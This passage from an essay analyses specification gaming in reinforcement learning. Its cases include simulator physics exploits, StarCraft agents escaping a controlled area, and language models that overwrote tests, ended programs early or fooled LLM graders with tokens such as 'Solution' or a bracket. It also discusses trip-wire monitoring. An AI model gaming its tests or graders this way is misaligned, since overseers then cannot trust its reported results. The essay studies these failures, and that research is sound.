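They prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one for reality, assuming that the best real policy does about as well in the simulator and that every transition possible in reality is also possible in the simulator. A penalty can discourage motion that shouldn't happen, but it can't add an effect that the simulator lacks, such as the bending of rubber pads. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) argues that changing the reward alone makes the policy's simulated experience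 resemble good real behaviour but still leaves the policy sub-optimal in reality, and it adds a stage of imitation.

Improving the physics engine does not fix a flawed reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. Perfect physics would not have prevented this, because turning a real block upside down also raises its bottom face. The developers needed to check which way up the red block was and whether it rested on the blue one.

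Sliding along walls involved both kinds of fault, one in the collision rule and one in the path measure. If only the measure had been corrected, a badly aimed step would still have moved the agent along the wall. Switching off sliding dealt with both faults, because it left only straight movements, which the path measure handled correctly.

Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments but call the line between them "necessarily fuzzy". In their example, agents learning to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II left the area where the training program controlled them, and the game's own fairly competent computer player took over the fighting. The researchers who trained the agents changed the boundary rule, so Dharna and colleagues class the case as a flawed environment. They would have classed it as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalized the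 handover instead.

It seems odd for the class of a behaviour to depend on a repair that someone chose afterwards. For a robot, it is more useful to ask whether the reward would still favour the wrong policy if the physics were correct:

| Behaviour | Change to the reward | Change to the environment | Would it work outside training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoving a peg through metal | Penalize overlap | Keep solid parts apart | No |
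| Flipping the Lego block | Check the block's orientation and position | No physics repair helps | Yes |
| Sliding along walls | Correct the path length, which removes part of the advantage | Stop the agent at walls | No, if the robot stops on contact |
| Handing over a StarCraft battle | Penalize the handover | Remove the handover | Only where the same handover exists |

### Exploits that still work after deployment

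The last column matters for testing as well as for repairs. A real trial exposes the shove because the peg stays outside the hole and the return collapses. A trial with real Lego blocks would give the flip a high score, so someone has to watch what the policy does, because a developer who compared only simulated and real returns would conclude that it had transferred perfectly.

Software faults can persist after deployment in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system for directing traffic whose designers assumed that the routing software had no bugs or security holes. If the system found a bug, it could exploit it while directing real traffic. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites documented cases from programming tasks in which language models overwrote the tests for their code or ended programs early to get passing scores, neither of which requires a simulator. Likewise, for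 an agent whose job is to play a video game, a glitch in the game is part of the deployment environment.

Some exploits rely on real physics but work only in one place. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a circuit on real hardware to produce a steady signal at 25 kilohertz, leaving out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed a rapidly fluctuating signal. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified waves from nearby computers, and these waves were steady enough over the 2-millisecond scoring period to earn the high score. The circuit would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. Training on real hardware therefore rules out simulator artifacts, but the result can still depend on conditions peculiar to the laboratory.

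### What an exploit reveals about the policy

When a policy shoves a peg through metal, that by itself is no evidence that it has worked out that it is in a simulator, because training responds to the return and not to how the policy obtained it. Dharna and colleagues make this point about the StarCraft agents, writing that reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish between taking part in a simulation and exploiting the software around it.

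A policy is especially unlikely to represent the difference between simulation and reality when every training instance contains the same error. If the peg can pass through metal in every instance, the policy never encounters solid metal. Very simple systems can also rely on a simulator's errors. The four-legged robot whose best simulated gaits did badly in reality had only two adjustable joint settings, which can't represent anything about simulators.

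When a policy with memory tests the wall before shoving it, the policy distinguishes some instances from others. But it may represent only whether a wall is soft or hard, just as a person can tell ice from tarmac without knowing why they differ.

Amodei and colleagues suggest planting "trip wires", deliberate vulnerabilities that a well-behaved agent should leave alone, and monitoring whether the agent uses them. In a physics simulator, a trip wire could show that training can find a certain kind of fault. It would show little about what the policy represents, because an ordinary policy would use any fault that increases its reward, planted or not. A better test would keep the physics the same and change only the signs that a scene is simulated, such as the appearance of the room. If the policy stopped shoving when the room looked real, it would at least be responding to that difference.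 Training only in simulation does not reward learning such a response.

Language models that practise many tasks under one faulty grader are in a similar position to a policy trained with a shared artifact. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a small network learned single-digit multiplication from a grader that accepted the correct answers and some wrong ones. The rate of false acceptances stayed fixed, while the number of questions for which the grader accepted the same wrong answer varied. Because every question's update changed the same weights, training suppressed wrong answers that were accepted for few questions and amplified those accepted for many. This resembles the peg task, where shoving wins only if enough instances let the peg through. Larger models have also exploited shared faults. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model's answers shrank to openings such as "Solution",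 which its language-model grader consistently rewarded. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a model that got past its grader with a single bracket. These graders gave the wrong reward for an answer, so correcting the grader is enough, whereas the peg simulator computed the wrong consequence of an action. Language models also learn from text that describes tests and graders, so the reasons for doubting that a robot policy represents its simulator as a simulator apply less strongly to them.
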